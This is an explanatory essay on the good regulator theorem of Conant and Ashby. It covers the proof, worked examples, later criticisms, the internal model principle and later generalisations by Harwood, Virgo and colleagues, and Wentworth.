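# The good regulator theorem: must every good controller model its system?

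## Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem and its proof

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, an article in the *International Journal of Systems Science*. Engineers often start to control a complicated system by building a model of it. Conant and Ashby mention models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. People made such models in the hope that they would help, but nobody had shown that good control required them, so a sponsor could always suspect that some other method would do the job for less. Conant and Ashby asked whether a model is necessary for good control or only one way to achieve it.

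Beyond engineering, Conant and Ashby hoped to lay the basis for what they called a theoretical neurology. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its surroundings, but only as a possibility. If every successful regulator has to model what it regulates, and the brain is the regulator that keeps its owner alive, then the brain has to make models, and experimenters would know what to look for.

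Ashby (1903–1972) worked as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist from 1930 to 1959 and developed his ideas on cybernetics in his spare time, according to the University of Illinois Archives' page *W. Ross Ashby*. In 1946 he noted in his journal a plan for an "isomorphism making machine". By March 1948 he had it working as the homeostat, an electromechanical device that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) contains the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator can limit the variety of outcomes only if its own responses have enough variety. He taught at the University of Illinois from 1960 until he retired in 1970. Conant, one of his students, had published a paper in 1969 on how much information a regulator needs.

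### Regulators, outcomes and entropy

Conant and Ashby explain their terms with a hunter shooting at a pheasant that flies past. The disturbances, D, are the bird's angle of approach, changes in the wind and light, and any awkwardness in the hunter's stance. The regulator is the part that chooses an action R to influence the result, here the hunter's brain. The remaining dynamics of the bird and gun make up the system, whose state is S. State and action together produce an outcome Z, which is where the shot goes. The good outcomes, here the hits, form a set G. The regulator is good if, whatever the disturbance, its action combines with the state to produce an outcome in G.

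That is close to what anyone would mean by good control, and Conant and Ashby, who took the scheme from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), remark that it had survived twenty years of scrutiny. For the theorem, though, they use a different standard. One can also judge a regulator by how spread out its outcomes are, and the measure they chose for this is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ P[z] log₂ P[z]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes z. Entropy is zero bits when one outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Engineers often use the root-mean-square error instead, but that requires numerical outcomes. Entropy also works when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl or the amino-acid chains that a ribosome makes. Conant and Ashby observe that the two measures tend to agree, though one can construct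 cases where they disagree. They define successful regulation as making H(Z) as small as possible.

This choice leaves G out. A hunter who always misses by exactly one yard has an outcome entropy of zero, the same as a hunter who never misses. "Good" in the theorem means that the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it, whether or not anybody wants that outcome.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. Because the blood has to cool first, some variation always remains and the entropy cannot reach zero. But the cow also has nerves in its skin, which let its nervous system react to cold air directly. When ice-cold air is driven past the animal, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling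 first. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and from then on mainly have control by cause in mind, although they hold that the theorem covers both.

### What they meant by a model

Conant and Ashby had more trouble defining "model". A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model. So is a relief model of Switzerland, even if its mountains are too tall for their width, and perhaps a subway map, on which only the connections are accurate. Electrons flowing through conducting sheets can model water flowing under Arizona. They found no natural point in such a series where the examples stop being models.

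Mathematics has a stricter notion, isomorphism, which is a one-to-one correspondence between two things that preserves their structure. A homomorphism also preserves structure but may send several items to the same one, losing detail. These ideas, too, have many versions outside the branch of mathematics where they began, and Conant and Ashby go through several of them, for groups, for machines with internal states, and for black boxes known only by their inputs and outputs. They concede that it might seem possible to assert practically anything, including the claim in their own title, and make it true "simply by adjusting the definitions".

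Conant and Ashby chose one definition of a model for their theorem. A regulator is a model of the system if its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". A mapping, or deterministic function, gives exactly one output for each input. So the regulator is a model if anyone who knew the system's state and the mapping could say for certain what the regulator would do.

### The theorem and its proof

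The proof needs much less than the discussion of hunters and cows suggests. Disturbances disappear from it, and what remains is a random state S, an action R and an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby assume the following:

- The state and the action fix the outcome. There is a function ψ with Z = ψ(R,S), and no further randomness enters.
- The states have fixed probabilities P[S].
- The regulator's policy is a set of probabilities P[R|S], one distribution over actions for each state, which means that the regulator in effect sees S directly.
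- All the policies that reach the minimum of H(Z) produce the same probabilities for the outcomes. Conant and Ashby make this assumption only for convenience, and a later version of the theorem does without it.

The probability of an outcome z is the sum of P[s] × P[r|s] over every pair of action r and state s for which ψ(r,s) = z. Since P[S] and ψ are given, a designer can change only the policy. An optimal regulator is one whose policy minimizes H(Z). According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's actions are related to the system's states by a mapping h from S to R, written R = h(S).

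The main step of the proof is a lemma. *In any one state, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome.* Suppose this were false for some optimal regulator. Then in some state s it sometimes plays r₁, which leads to an outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p and q be the total probabilities of z₁ and z₂ over all states, with the outcomes labelled so that p ≥ q. If the policy changes only in state s, so that the regulator plays r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less, the probability of z₁ rises to p + Δ, that of z₂ falls to q − Δ, and the probabilities of all other outcomes stay the same.

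What happens to the entropy? Only two terms of the sum have changed, and differentiating them with respect to Δ gives

dH/dΔ = log₂[(q − Δ)/(p + Δ)]

For any Δ above zero, the fraction is less than one, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. Conant and Ashby rely on the general property that moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always makes the result more predictable. The altered regulator therefore produces lower entropy than the supposedly optimal one, which is a contradiction and proves the lemma.

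The lemma makes the outcome a deterministic function of the state, but the action may still be random, because two actions may lead to the same outcome in a given state, and an optimal regulator can choose between them at random. The last step of the proof removes this randomness by selecting, for each state, one of the actions the regulator sometimes takes there and having the regulator always take it. By the lemma, the outcome in each state stays the same, so H(Z) stays at its minimum. Every probability in P[R|S] is now zero or one, so the policy is a mapping from states to actions.

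Conant and Ashby call the resulting policy the simplest "in an obvious sense", by which they mean only that it contains no needless randomness. This definition ignores how many parts the regulator has, how much it remembers and how long a description of it would be, so a huge lookup table meets it just as well as a single lever.

### An example with three states

Take a system with three equally likely states and a regulator with three actions. The table shows the outcome for each combination.

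| State | Action r₁ | Action r₂ | Action r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | z₁ | z₃ | z₂ |
| s₂ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |
| s₃ | z₃ | z₂ | z₁ |

Suppose the regulator plays r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃, and in s₁ tosses a fair coin between r₁ and r₂. In s₂ and s₃ the outcome is always z₁. In s₁ it is z₁ half the time and z₃ the other half. Overall z₁ has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ has the remaining 1/6, so

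H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits

By the lemma, this regulator cannot be optimal, because the two actions it uses in s₁ have different outcomes. The proof also shows how to improve it. The more likely outcome overall is z₁, which r₁ produces in s₁, so the coin should favour r₁. If the coin selects r₁ with probability 3/4, the probability of z₁ rises to 11/12 and the entropy drops to about 0.41 bits. If the regulator always plays r₁ in s₁, z₁ is certain and the entropy is 0.

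Now suppose the regulator tosses the coin in s₂ instead, to choose between r₂ and r₃, and plays r₁ in s₁ and r₃ in s₃. Both r₂ and r₃ give z₁ in s₂, so the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is still 0. No regulator could do better, yet this one's action is not a function of the state. It would be a counterexample to the theorem if the theorem did not include the word "simplest".

Without the coin, the regulator must always play either r₂ or r₃ in s₂. If it plays r₂, each state has its own action, so an observer could infer the state from the action. If it plays r₃, an observer who sees r₃ cannot tell whether the system is in s₂ or s₃. The action then reveals only about 0.92 of the state's log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy. The theorem does not distinguish between these regulators, because both are deterministic and both reduce the outcome's entropy to zero.

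This does not fit the abstract, where Conant and Ashby write that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is one-to-one, and the regulator that plays r₃ in two states is not. It is also simpler in the everyday sense, since it uses two actions and the other regulator uses three. Later in the paper they use the looser phrase "a homo- or isomorphism", and a homomorphism can merge states. The objections to calling the regulator a model start from the fact that the proof does not limit how many states can be merged.

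One more regulator in the table reaches zero. It plays r₃ in s₁, r₁ in s₂ and r₂ in s₃, and the outcome is z₂ every time. If z₁ is a hit and z₂ a miss, this is the hunter who reliably shoots a yard wide, and the theorem rates the two performances as equal. (The example thus breaks the assumption that all optimal policies share one outcome distribution, without damage to the result, because the last step of the proof works on one optimal policy at a time.)

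### What Conant and Ashby concluded

The theorem narrows a designer's search. There are infinitely many random policies, but the designer only needs to consider mappings from states to actions, and the three-state example has only 27. Conant and Ashby add that the probabilities of the states need not stay constant. If the probabilities drift slowly, the best mapping changes with them, and the regulator becomes what Conant and Ashby call a time-varying model.

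Conant and Ashby drew broader conclusions from the theorem. They wrote that it changes model-making "from optional to compulsory". Wherever regulation succeeds, they argued, a sufficiently similar model exists, either because someone built it or because it developed unnoticed as the regulator improved. They applied this to the brain by comparing it with the heart. Two centuries earlier, they wrote, people assumed that whatever the heart did was right, whereas hydraulic engineers now know what a pump should do and can measure how well the heart does it. The theory of regulation would provide a similar standard for the brain. They concluded that the brain "must" model its environment.

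Conant and Ashby's own comments on the proof are more modest. They say the theorem allows for other regulators that do just as well as the simplest one without being models, so "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands". (A reguland is the system under regulation.) They call all the regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex", which, in the proof's sense of simplicity, means that they use randomness they do not need. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the paper does not strictly establish its title even on its own terms, since the title refers to every good regulator and the theorem covers only some. Conant and Ashby could reply that the unneeded randomness can always be removed from an optimal regulator without making it perform worse. That is true, and it supports the claim that some optimal regulator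 is a mapping. But a brain with a little harmless noise in it would fall outside the theorem, and for the brains the theorem does cover, the proof settles only which action follows which state.

The theorem has still been widely cited. Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) put the paper's citations at 1,317 and complained that people invoke it to support sweeping claims about how to organise society or build an ethical superintelligence; the count has since passed 1,700. As Virgo and colleagues recount, control theorists took up the idea in the internal model principle of 1976, and cognitive scientists still draw on it, especially in work on the free energy principle, a theory that living things persist by limiting the surprise in what they sense. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) argues from that principle that an organism becomes a model of its environment over its lifetime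 and over evolution, and calls the conclusion "entirely consistent" with Conant and Ashby. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) also treats the idea as a foundation of predictive theories of the brain, but reports the criticism that the 1970 definitions are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the claim in the title. In writing on AI, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relies on the theorem for the requirement that any decision-maker have a good model of the environment it manipulates, which is the claim of Conant and Ashby's title more than of their proof. Others have used the theorem to argue that machines could be conscious, an inference that *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects while granting that regulation needs internal models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the theorem's spirit has inspired many people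 but that the theorem itself depends on premises that are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

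## Thermostats, doorstops and constant actions: what the theorem does not show

If we change one column of the three-state table so that r₁ leads to z₁ in every state, a regulator that always plays r₁ will always produce z₁. The outcome's entropy is then zero, the policy is deterministic, and the action is a constant function of the state. This regulator meets every condition of the 1970 theorem, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the system. But its actions carry no information about the state, and it would perform equally well without sensors.

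Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, moves the example to a golf course where the ground slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball rolls in whatever the angle of the putter. A regulator that fixes the angle at 63 degrees is optimal and as simple as possible, but 63 degrees does not model the position of the hole in any interesting sense. The definition that counts it as a model would also count a stopped clock as a model of the weather, because the clock's reading is a constant function of the weather.

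A regulator that merely copies its input, as a length of wire could, also qualifies as a model. If the outcome is the difference R − S, the best policy is to output S unchanged. Wentworth objected that the proof gives the regulator S to begin with, so this identity function counts as a model even though the regulator had nothing to work out. Richens and colleagues, who proved their own theorem about world models in 2025, also find the 1970 notion of a model too weak.

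A defender of the theorem could answer that a constant action succeeds only where the system hardly needs regulating. If every state requires a different action, as it does when the regulator in the original table aims for z₂, the optimal mapping must be one-to-one, so the state can be inferred from the action. That is correct, but it depends on an extra premise about the system, which Conant and Ashby did not include. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood allows, "if we were being very generous", that being a function of the state is necessary but not sufficient for modelling the system. He prefers to treat the theorem as a result about random variables and entropy that shows little about models.

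### What the regulator can see

Conant and Ashby drew one diagram for control by cause and another for control by error, but their proof uses a policy, P[R|S], that matches neither diagram. They knew they had left out the regulator's inputs and presented this as a strength, because the theorem then applied to both arrangements.

Wentworth objects that Conant and Ashby replaced the problem with an easier one. A real regulator has an observation X, and its designer can choose only P[R|X]. Where X determines S, the simplification does no harm, because the regulator could work out S and the proof still holds. Where X is unreliable, the conclusion can be false. If the hunter misjudges the wind one time in ten, he will sometimes aim differently at the same bird in the same wind, so his action is not a function of S, even if nobody with his eyesight could shoot better.

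Harwood repaired this part in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. In his version the regulator may see only part of the system, say the first five bits of a ten-bit state, and the outcome may be random even when S and R are given. He shows that a regulator with minimal outcome entropy and no needless randomness is a deterministic function of X, and that it takes the same action after any two observations that lead to the same posterior P[S|X]. In place of the 1970 lemma he uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. A regulator that chooses at random between actions with different effects on the outcome can therefore always lower the outcome entropy by settling on one of them.

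This answers the objection about S, but Harwood notes that in some set-ups a good regulator still gives the same output for every observation. He also stresses that his theorem, like the original, concerns only the regulator's behaviour and does not specify its internal machinery.

Some of the trouble comes from how the paper is written. When the mathematician John Baez tried to explain the theorem in a 2016 blog post, he found that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state their hypotheses or their conclusion, so he guessed at the theorem's core and proved that instead. Virgo and colleagues credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing earlier that the paper does not prove what its title claims. Harwood agrees that the paper is hard to read but found the mathematics simple once he had extracted it, so Baez's difficulty reflects a problem with the exposition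 more than with the theorem.

### Predictable outcomes and good ones

The hunter who always misses by a yard is a slightly artificial case, because he could presumably shoot straight if he tried. A commenter on Wentworth's LessWrong essay gave an example in which trying to get a good outcome raises the entropy. A town's streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to keep them clean succeeds in some weeks and fails in others, depending on luck, while one that does nothing gets streets full of garbage every week. Doing nothing therefore has an outcome entropy of zero, which Conant and Ashby call successful regulation.

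Another commenter replied that "good" in this theorem only means good at keeping the outcome regular. Conant and Ashby state this definition explicitly and never claim that low entropy is the same as high utility. Thobani passes on a related suggestion that they may have seen narrowing the range of outcomes as the hard part and where to centre it as a matter of choice. This fits a thermostat, which has a dial for setting the temperature, but not the garbage example, where the bad outcome is easy to guarantee and the good one is not. It also doesn't fit Conant and Ashby's own use of the theorem. They wanted to learn about the brain as a regulator for survival, and an animal's temperature can be very regular even when the animal is dead.

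Wentworth suggested that the choice of entropy as the quantity to minimize matters less than it seems, because one can choose which variable's entropy to minimize. One can give every outcome a utility U, shifted so that no utility is above zero, and attach −U coin flips to each outcome. Worse outcomes then carry more randomness, so a regulator that minimizes the joint entropy of outcome and flips should avoid them.

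This needs a correction, as the garbage example shows. Suppose clean streets have utility 0 and dirty streets −1, so that dirty streets come with one coin flip. Doing nothing produces 1 bit of entropy from the flip. If cleaning works half the time, it produces 1.5 bits, with 1 bit from the uncertainty about the streets and an average of half a bit from the flip. Entropy still favours doing nothing, although cleaning has the higher expected utility (−0.5 against −1). The total entropy is H(Z) plus the expected number of flips, so minimising it doesn't always maximise expected utility. A commenter worked out that adding log₂ P[z] to the number of flips for each outcome z cancels H(Z), so that the total depends only on expected utility. But P[z] depends on the regulator's policy, so the number of flips has to be adjusted whenever the policy changes.

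Even without that complication, the coin flips make the outcome random given the state and the action, whereas the 1970 proof requires the state and the action to determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R,S). Wentworth conceded that the original proof does not work with his construction.

### Thermostats and feedback

When Harwood published *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter asked him for one practical example of a system to which the original theorem applies. The commenter wrote that a room thermostat holds the temperature its user sets without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or the rest of control theory. The theorem doesn't include time, the outcome has no effect on the system, and the regulator receives no information about the outcome.

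Harwood did not produce an example. He called it a toy model, of interest for the theory of agents but probably useless to engineers, and defended entropy as one component of control. He said a thermostat could achieve an average of 25 °C while the room varied between −25 and 75 °C, and a better one would keep it within a narrower range. The commenter answered that a worse thermostat could keep the room within an equally narrow range around 40 °C. Harwood accepted that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name, but thought it too late to change after 55 years.

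Conant and Ashby would have placed the thermostat among the inferior, error-controlled regulators. How much a regulator loses by waiting for an error depends on the disturbance and on the controller. Let s be the distance of a system from its target, r the regulator's action and d a disturbance, with

ds/dt = −s + r + d, and d = 5

Left alone, the system settles at s = 5. If the regulator pushes back in proportion to the error, with r = −9s, the system settles where −10s + 5 = 0, at an error of 0.5. A stronger push makes the error smaller but cannot remove it, because the regulator acts only when there is an error.

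The regulator can also add up the error over time, which engineers call integral control. It stores a number q, which changes at the rate dq/dt = s, where s is the error, and acts with r = −q. The system can come to rest only when q stops changing, so s must be 0, and then −q + 5 = 0 gives q = 5. The regulator now contains a number equal to the disturbance d. If d moves to 8, q climbs to 8. Conant and Ashby are right that some variation remains while the error lasts, but against a steady disturbance the regulator ends up exactly on target using only feedback.

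The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalized this in 1976 as the internal model principle, which is separate from the 1970 theorem and has its own assumptions and proof. The controller needs a part that can hold a constant value to cancel a constant disturbance, and a part that can oscillate at the same frequency to cancel an oscillating one. Huang, Isidori and colleagues trace the idea from engineering into the life sciences in *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience* (2019).

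Wonham also gave an abstract version, which Harwood explains in *The Internal Model Principle*. The controller and its environment change together in steps, by a deterministic rule, and the following must hold:

- The pair stays for ever within a set of good states.
- Anyone who knew the rule and saw the whole sequence of controller states could work out which good state the pair started from (detectability).
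- While the pair is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, because there is no error signal to push it (the feedback condition).

Then each joint state in which the pair remains has its own controller state, and the controller steps through its states in parallel with the environment. If two of these joint states shared a controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence from both, since there is no error signal. Nobody could then tell from the sequence which joint state the pair had started in, which contradicts detectability.

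This is more than Conant and Ashby proved, because it concerns the controller's internal state as well as its actions and rules out a constant controller in a changing environment. But the assumptions are strong, and Thobani argues that its notion of a model is still too permissive. His first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground. Under a suitable description of the terrain, the spring meets all the conditions, although it only responds to the ground and could not be used to predict the next bump.

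One could amend the principle to require that the environment stop acting on the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani's second example is a rock that satisfies even this version. Alternating high and low waves hit a beach. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and later waves do not affect it. The rock also emits radiation at regular intervals, which serves as a clock. Its position records the first wave and its clock records the time, and together these determine the height of the present wave. Grouping the rock's states by the wave that accompanies them gives a one-to-one match, so the rock counts as a model of the sea.

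Thobani concludes that mappings are easy to find. In his view, a model has to make predictions about the system that somebody, or the controller itself, can use to succeed at a task. The integral controller does better on this test than the rock. Its stored 5 cancels the disturbance, and would keep doing so if someone cut the error signal, as long as the disturbance stayed the same.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

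An ordinary household thermostat has no integrator. In a simple example that uses whole degrees, the room warms by 1 degree in each time step if the heater is on and cools by 1 degree if the heater is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches the heater off at 21 or above and on at 19 or below. At 20 it leaves the heater as it was. The room goes from 19 to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, through four pairs of heater setting and temperature: (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20).

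Neither theorem discussed so far covers this device. The 1970 definition requires the heater's action to be a function of the temperature, but at 20 degrees the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off. The device also fails the feedback condition of the internal model principle. Both 19 and 20 degrees are good states, but "on" is followed by "on" if the room was at 19 and by "off" if it was at 20.

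Virgo and colleagues presented a theorem at an artificial life conference in October 2025 that does cover it. They return to the everyday sense of "good" that Conant and Ashby had set aside. An observer chooses a set G of pairs that count as good, each consisting of an internal state c of the regulator and a state s of the system. Because G contains pairs, it can restrict the state of the room, or the regulator's own state, as with an animal that keeps itself warm. A regulating set is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that the regulator and system never leave once they are in it. The regulator is good if such a set exists. The theorem does not use entropy or simplicity, and the regulator need not observe the whole system, but both regulator and system must be deterministic and change in discrete steps.

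From the regulating set the observer reads off a belief for each internal state:

B(c) = all states s for which the pair (c, s) is in the regulating set

Anything we call a belief should change sensibly as evidence comes in. Suppose a person knows that the system's state is in B(c), takes the regulator's action r and receives an observation x. She can then work out which states are now possible. If c′ is the regulator's next internal state, B(c′) must contain all of these states. It may also contain others, since she is free to forget details.

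For the thermostat, "on" stands for the belief "19 or 20" and "off" for "20 or 21". There are four cases to check.

| Heater and belief | Reading after one step | Temperature now possible | Heater and belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| on: 19 or 20 | 20 | 20 | on: 19 or 20 |
| on: 19 or 20 | 21 | 21 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | 20 | 20 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | 19 | 19 | on: 19 or 20 |

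In each row, the last column includes the temperature in the third column, so the beliefs update consistently. The updates also discard information, because the reading gives the exact temperature and the thermostat keeps only one bit of it.

In the general case, if s is in B(c), then (c, s) is in the regulating set. One step later the pair has become some (c′, s′), and because pairs never leave the regulating set, s′ is in B(c′). So the new belief includes every state that could have come about. Because the regulating set lies inside G, the goal is met in every state the regulator "believes" possible. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment. Conversely, if an observer can find beliefs about the true environment that update in this way, are not all empty and always satisfy the goal, the regulator is good.

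Under the theorem, even a doorstop has a model. It has one internal state, one action and one observation, and the theorem assigns it a single belief, that the door and everything around it are somewhere in the regulating set. This belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept the result and call the model trivial. However complicated the environment is, no difference in it corresponds to a difference within the doorstop. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose internal state changes with every clue. The thermostat, with two beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop.

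The theorem avoids counterexamples because the observer supplies part of the model. Suppose the observer accepts any temperature from 19 to 25. The same thermostat now has a larger regulating set, in which "on" means "19 to 24" and "off" means "20 to 25", and these beliefs update just as consistently. Nothing in the thermostat determines which of the two readings is correct. The observer also chooses which environment the beliefs are about, and the theorem holds for any environment in which the device would succeed, including one it will never be in. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

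They do not think the choice is arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. If someone wired the thermostat backwards, so that it heated a hot room and let a cold one get colder, no regulating set would exist and no such beliefs would fit. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), connected these interpretations to the control theorists' notion of a model, but only for controllers that can observe the whole system they control.

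In this form, the theorem no longer supports the uses Conant and Ashby had in mind. Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to advise designers to start by building a model, since a doorstop is enough to hold a door open. The theorem also gives experimenters little guidance. An experimenter who opened the thermostat would find a switch with two positions, and would need to know the room, the goal and the regulating set before interpreting one of them as "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues suggest that how far a regulator's model is more than trivial depends on how closely the regulator's internal states are intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet have a way to measure this.

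## Wentworth's repair: when a controller must store a model

If the model belongs partly to the observer, an experimenter cannot find it by looking inside the regulator. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, looked for conditions under which some part of the regulator must carry information about the system, regardless of who observes it. He developed these conditions in three steps in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*.

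In the first step, the regulator receives an observation X instead of the state S, and X contains enough information to work out S. Suppose a sensor reports a room's temperature sometimes in Celsius and sometimes in Fahrenheit. A simplest optimal regulator takes the same action at 20 °C and at 68 °F, because the room is in the same state and treating the readings differently gains nothing. Its action is therefore a function of S, although it never receives S. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended this version. This version rules out a regulator that just copies S, but it doesn't require the regulator to convert its readings to a common scale. A table with a separate entry for every reading would work equally well, as long as the entries for 20 °C and 68 °F match.

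The second step allows for observations that leave the state uncertain, and replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. If an outcome z has utility u(z), the expected utility of taking action r after observation x is

U(r, x) = Σₛ P[s|x] Σ_z P[z|r,s] u(z)

The overall expected utility is an average over observations, so a designer can choose the best action for each x separately. In this formula x appears only in the posterior, P[s|x], so two observations x and x′ with the same posterior have the same best actions. If several actions are equally good, a regulator could take one after x and another after x′, but Wentworth counts this as needless complexity, much as Conant and Ashby did with needless randomness. A simplest optimal regulator's action thus depends on X only through the posterior, though different posteriors may still lead to the same action.

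### The same result for entropy

Wentworth was not sure that this holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. The utility of an outcome after one observation doesn't depend on what happens after the others, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equally likely. After x₁ the regulator can produce either z₁ or z₂ with certainty, and after x₂ it can produce only z₂. Given x₁, the entropy of the outcome is zero whichever the regulator chooses. But choosing z₁ makes the overall entropy one bit, while z₂ keeps it at zero. So the designer can't treat each observation separately.

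Harwood's proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* avoids this difficulty by holding fixed everything the regulator does after other observations. Suppose that after x it takes r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q. Let A be the distribution of outcomes, over all observations, that would result if it always took r₁ after x, and let B be the distribution if it always took r₂. If q is strictly between 0 and 1 and A and B differ, the entropy of the actual distribution, H(qA + (1 − q)B), is greater than the average qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B). The regulator would therefore do better by always taking r₁ after x if H(A) is smaller, or r₂ if H(B) is smaller.

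Nearly the same argument works for two observations with equal posteriors. If the regulator takes action r₁ after x and r₂ after x′, the outcomes have the same distribution as if it had received one observation and picked between r₁ and r₂ at random. Using one of these actions after both observations would either reduce the entropy or leave it unchanged.

Harwood compares each policy only with altered versions of itself, so he does not need the 1970 paper's assumption that all optimal policies share one distribution of outcomes.

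Wentworth's result for utility, like Harwood's for entropy, is only about the controller's behaviour. A lookup table from observations to actions can satisfy it without calculating a posterior.

### Storing now and acting later

Wentworth split the regulator's work into two stages to study its internal structure. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary M, after which it can no longer access X. Later it receives another input, Y, and chooses its action R from M and Y alone. The outcome depends on R, S and Y, so Y in effect determines the task. Similarly, a surveyor might take notes at a building site and learn only back at the office what her client wants to know. The client's question determines which of her notes matter but gives her no more information about the site.

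Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense that it maximizes expected utility.
- Information arrives in two rounds, X and then Y, and the regulator must carry what it needs from the first round to the second.
- M contains as little information as possible, provided that the decisions remain optimal.
- The tasks are varied enough. For any two values of X with different posteriors, there is at least one possible Y for which the best actions differ.

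Under these conditions, M takes the same value for two observations exactly when they give the same posterior. The proof is short if we assume, as Wentworth does, only one optimal policy.

*Different posteriors give different M.* Suppose x and x′ have different posteriors but M(x) = M(x′). By the fourth condition, some task y requires different actions for x and x′. When y arrives, the regulator has the same M and Y in both cases, so it behaves the same way. It therefore behaves wrongly in at least one case, which contradicts optimality.

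*Equal posteriors give equal M.* If x and x′ have the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility for both, whatever the task, so their best actions agree for every y. Suppose M still gave them different values, m and m′. By the first half of the proof, all observations that lead to m or m′ share this posterior, so the regulator could merge the two values and still make every decision correctly. The merged summary would contain less information, which contradicts the third condition.

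The two halves of the proof rely on different conditions, so we can work out what remains if one fails. A regulator that does not need to limit its memory could store all of X, including irrelevant details, but observations that lead to different posteriors would still have different stored values. If instead the tasks lack variety, M can merge observations that lead to different posteriors, and if the same action is best in every case, M can be constant, as in the doorstop example.

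### A bet at two prices

Suppose X has four equally likely values, a, b, c and d, and S is either true or false. A ticket pays 1 if S is true and 0 otherwise. After the regulator has stored M, someone offers it the ticket at a price Y, which it can accept or decline. Buying earns, on average, the posterior probability that S is true minus Y, so the regulator should buy when that probability is higher than Y.

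| Reading | Probability that S is true | Price 0.5 | Price 0.7 | Value of M needed for both prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | decline | decline | m₁ |
| b | 0.2 | decline | decline | m₁ |
| c | 0.6 | buy | decline | m₂ |
| d | 0.8 | buy | buy | m₃ |

If the price is always 0.5, the regulator only has to store whether the reading was in {a, b} or {c, d}. Each case has probability 1/2, so M contains 1 bit. c and d have different posteriors, but no task requires the regulator to distinguish them, so the fourth condition fails.

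If the price may also be 0.7, the regulator needs three values of M, one for each distinct posterior. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy of M is 1.5 bits. Storing the raw reading would take 2 bits. The extra half bit would distinguish a from b, which does not help with any bet on S. Adding more prices would not increase the entropy of M, since M already separates all three posteriors.

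The fourth condition is easy to satisfy in principle. Any two different posteriors must disagree about the probability of at least one state, and a bet on that state at a price between the two probabilities requires different actions. But if we change the price from 0.7 to 0.6, a regulator that has seen c expects neither to gain nor to lose by buying. It can then treat c exactly like d, so two values of M are enough, although there are still three posteriors. When such ties are possible, the condition has to mean that no action is optimal for both observations. Wentworth says that his conclusion still holds without a unique optimal policy, but that the proof then has to keep track of sets of optimal strategies.

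The conditions also put performance strictly ahead of storage. If the two prices are equally likely, the regulator with three values earns an average of 0.0625 per offer. One that remembers only whether the reading was d, buying after d and declining otherwise, earns 0.05 and stores about 0.81 bits. A designer who had to pay for memory might well give up a fifth of the profit to save almost half the storage, and the summary would then no longer match the posterior.

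### Is the posterior in the summary?

Wentworth concluded that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". A commenter on his post objected that this is true only in a limited sense, and the betting example illustrates the problem. The regulator's memory contains only a label, m₁, m₂ or m₃, and nothing in m₂ corresponds to the number 0.6. If the posteriors were 0.3, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.9 instead, the same three labels would group the same readings and lead to the same purchases at both prices.

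The commenter developed the objection in *Natural Abstraction* (2023). The proof establishes only that the labels and the posteriors divide the observations into the same groups, but systems with different posteriors can produce the same grouping. To choose well on every possible task, the regulator also needs a rule for using each label that reflects what the label implies about S. So the label and the rule together encode the posterior. The rule need not come from the observation, since a designer or evolution could have built it in beforehand.

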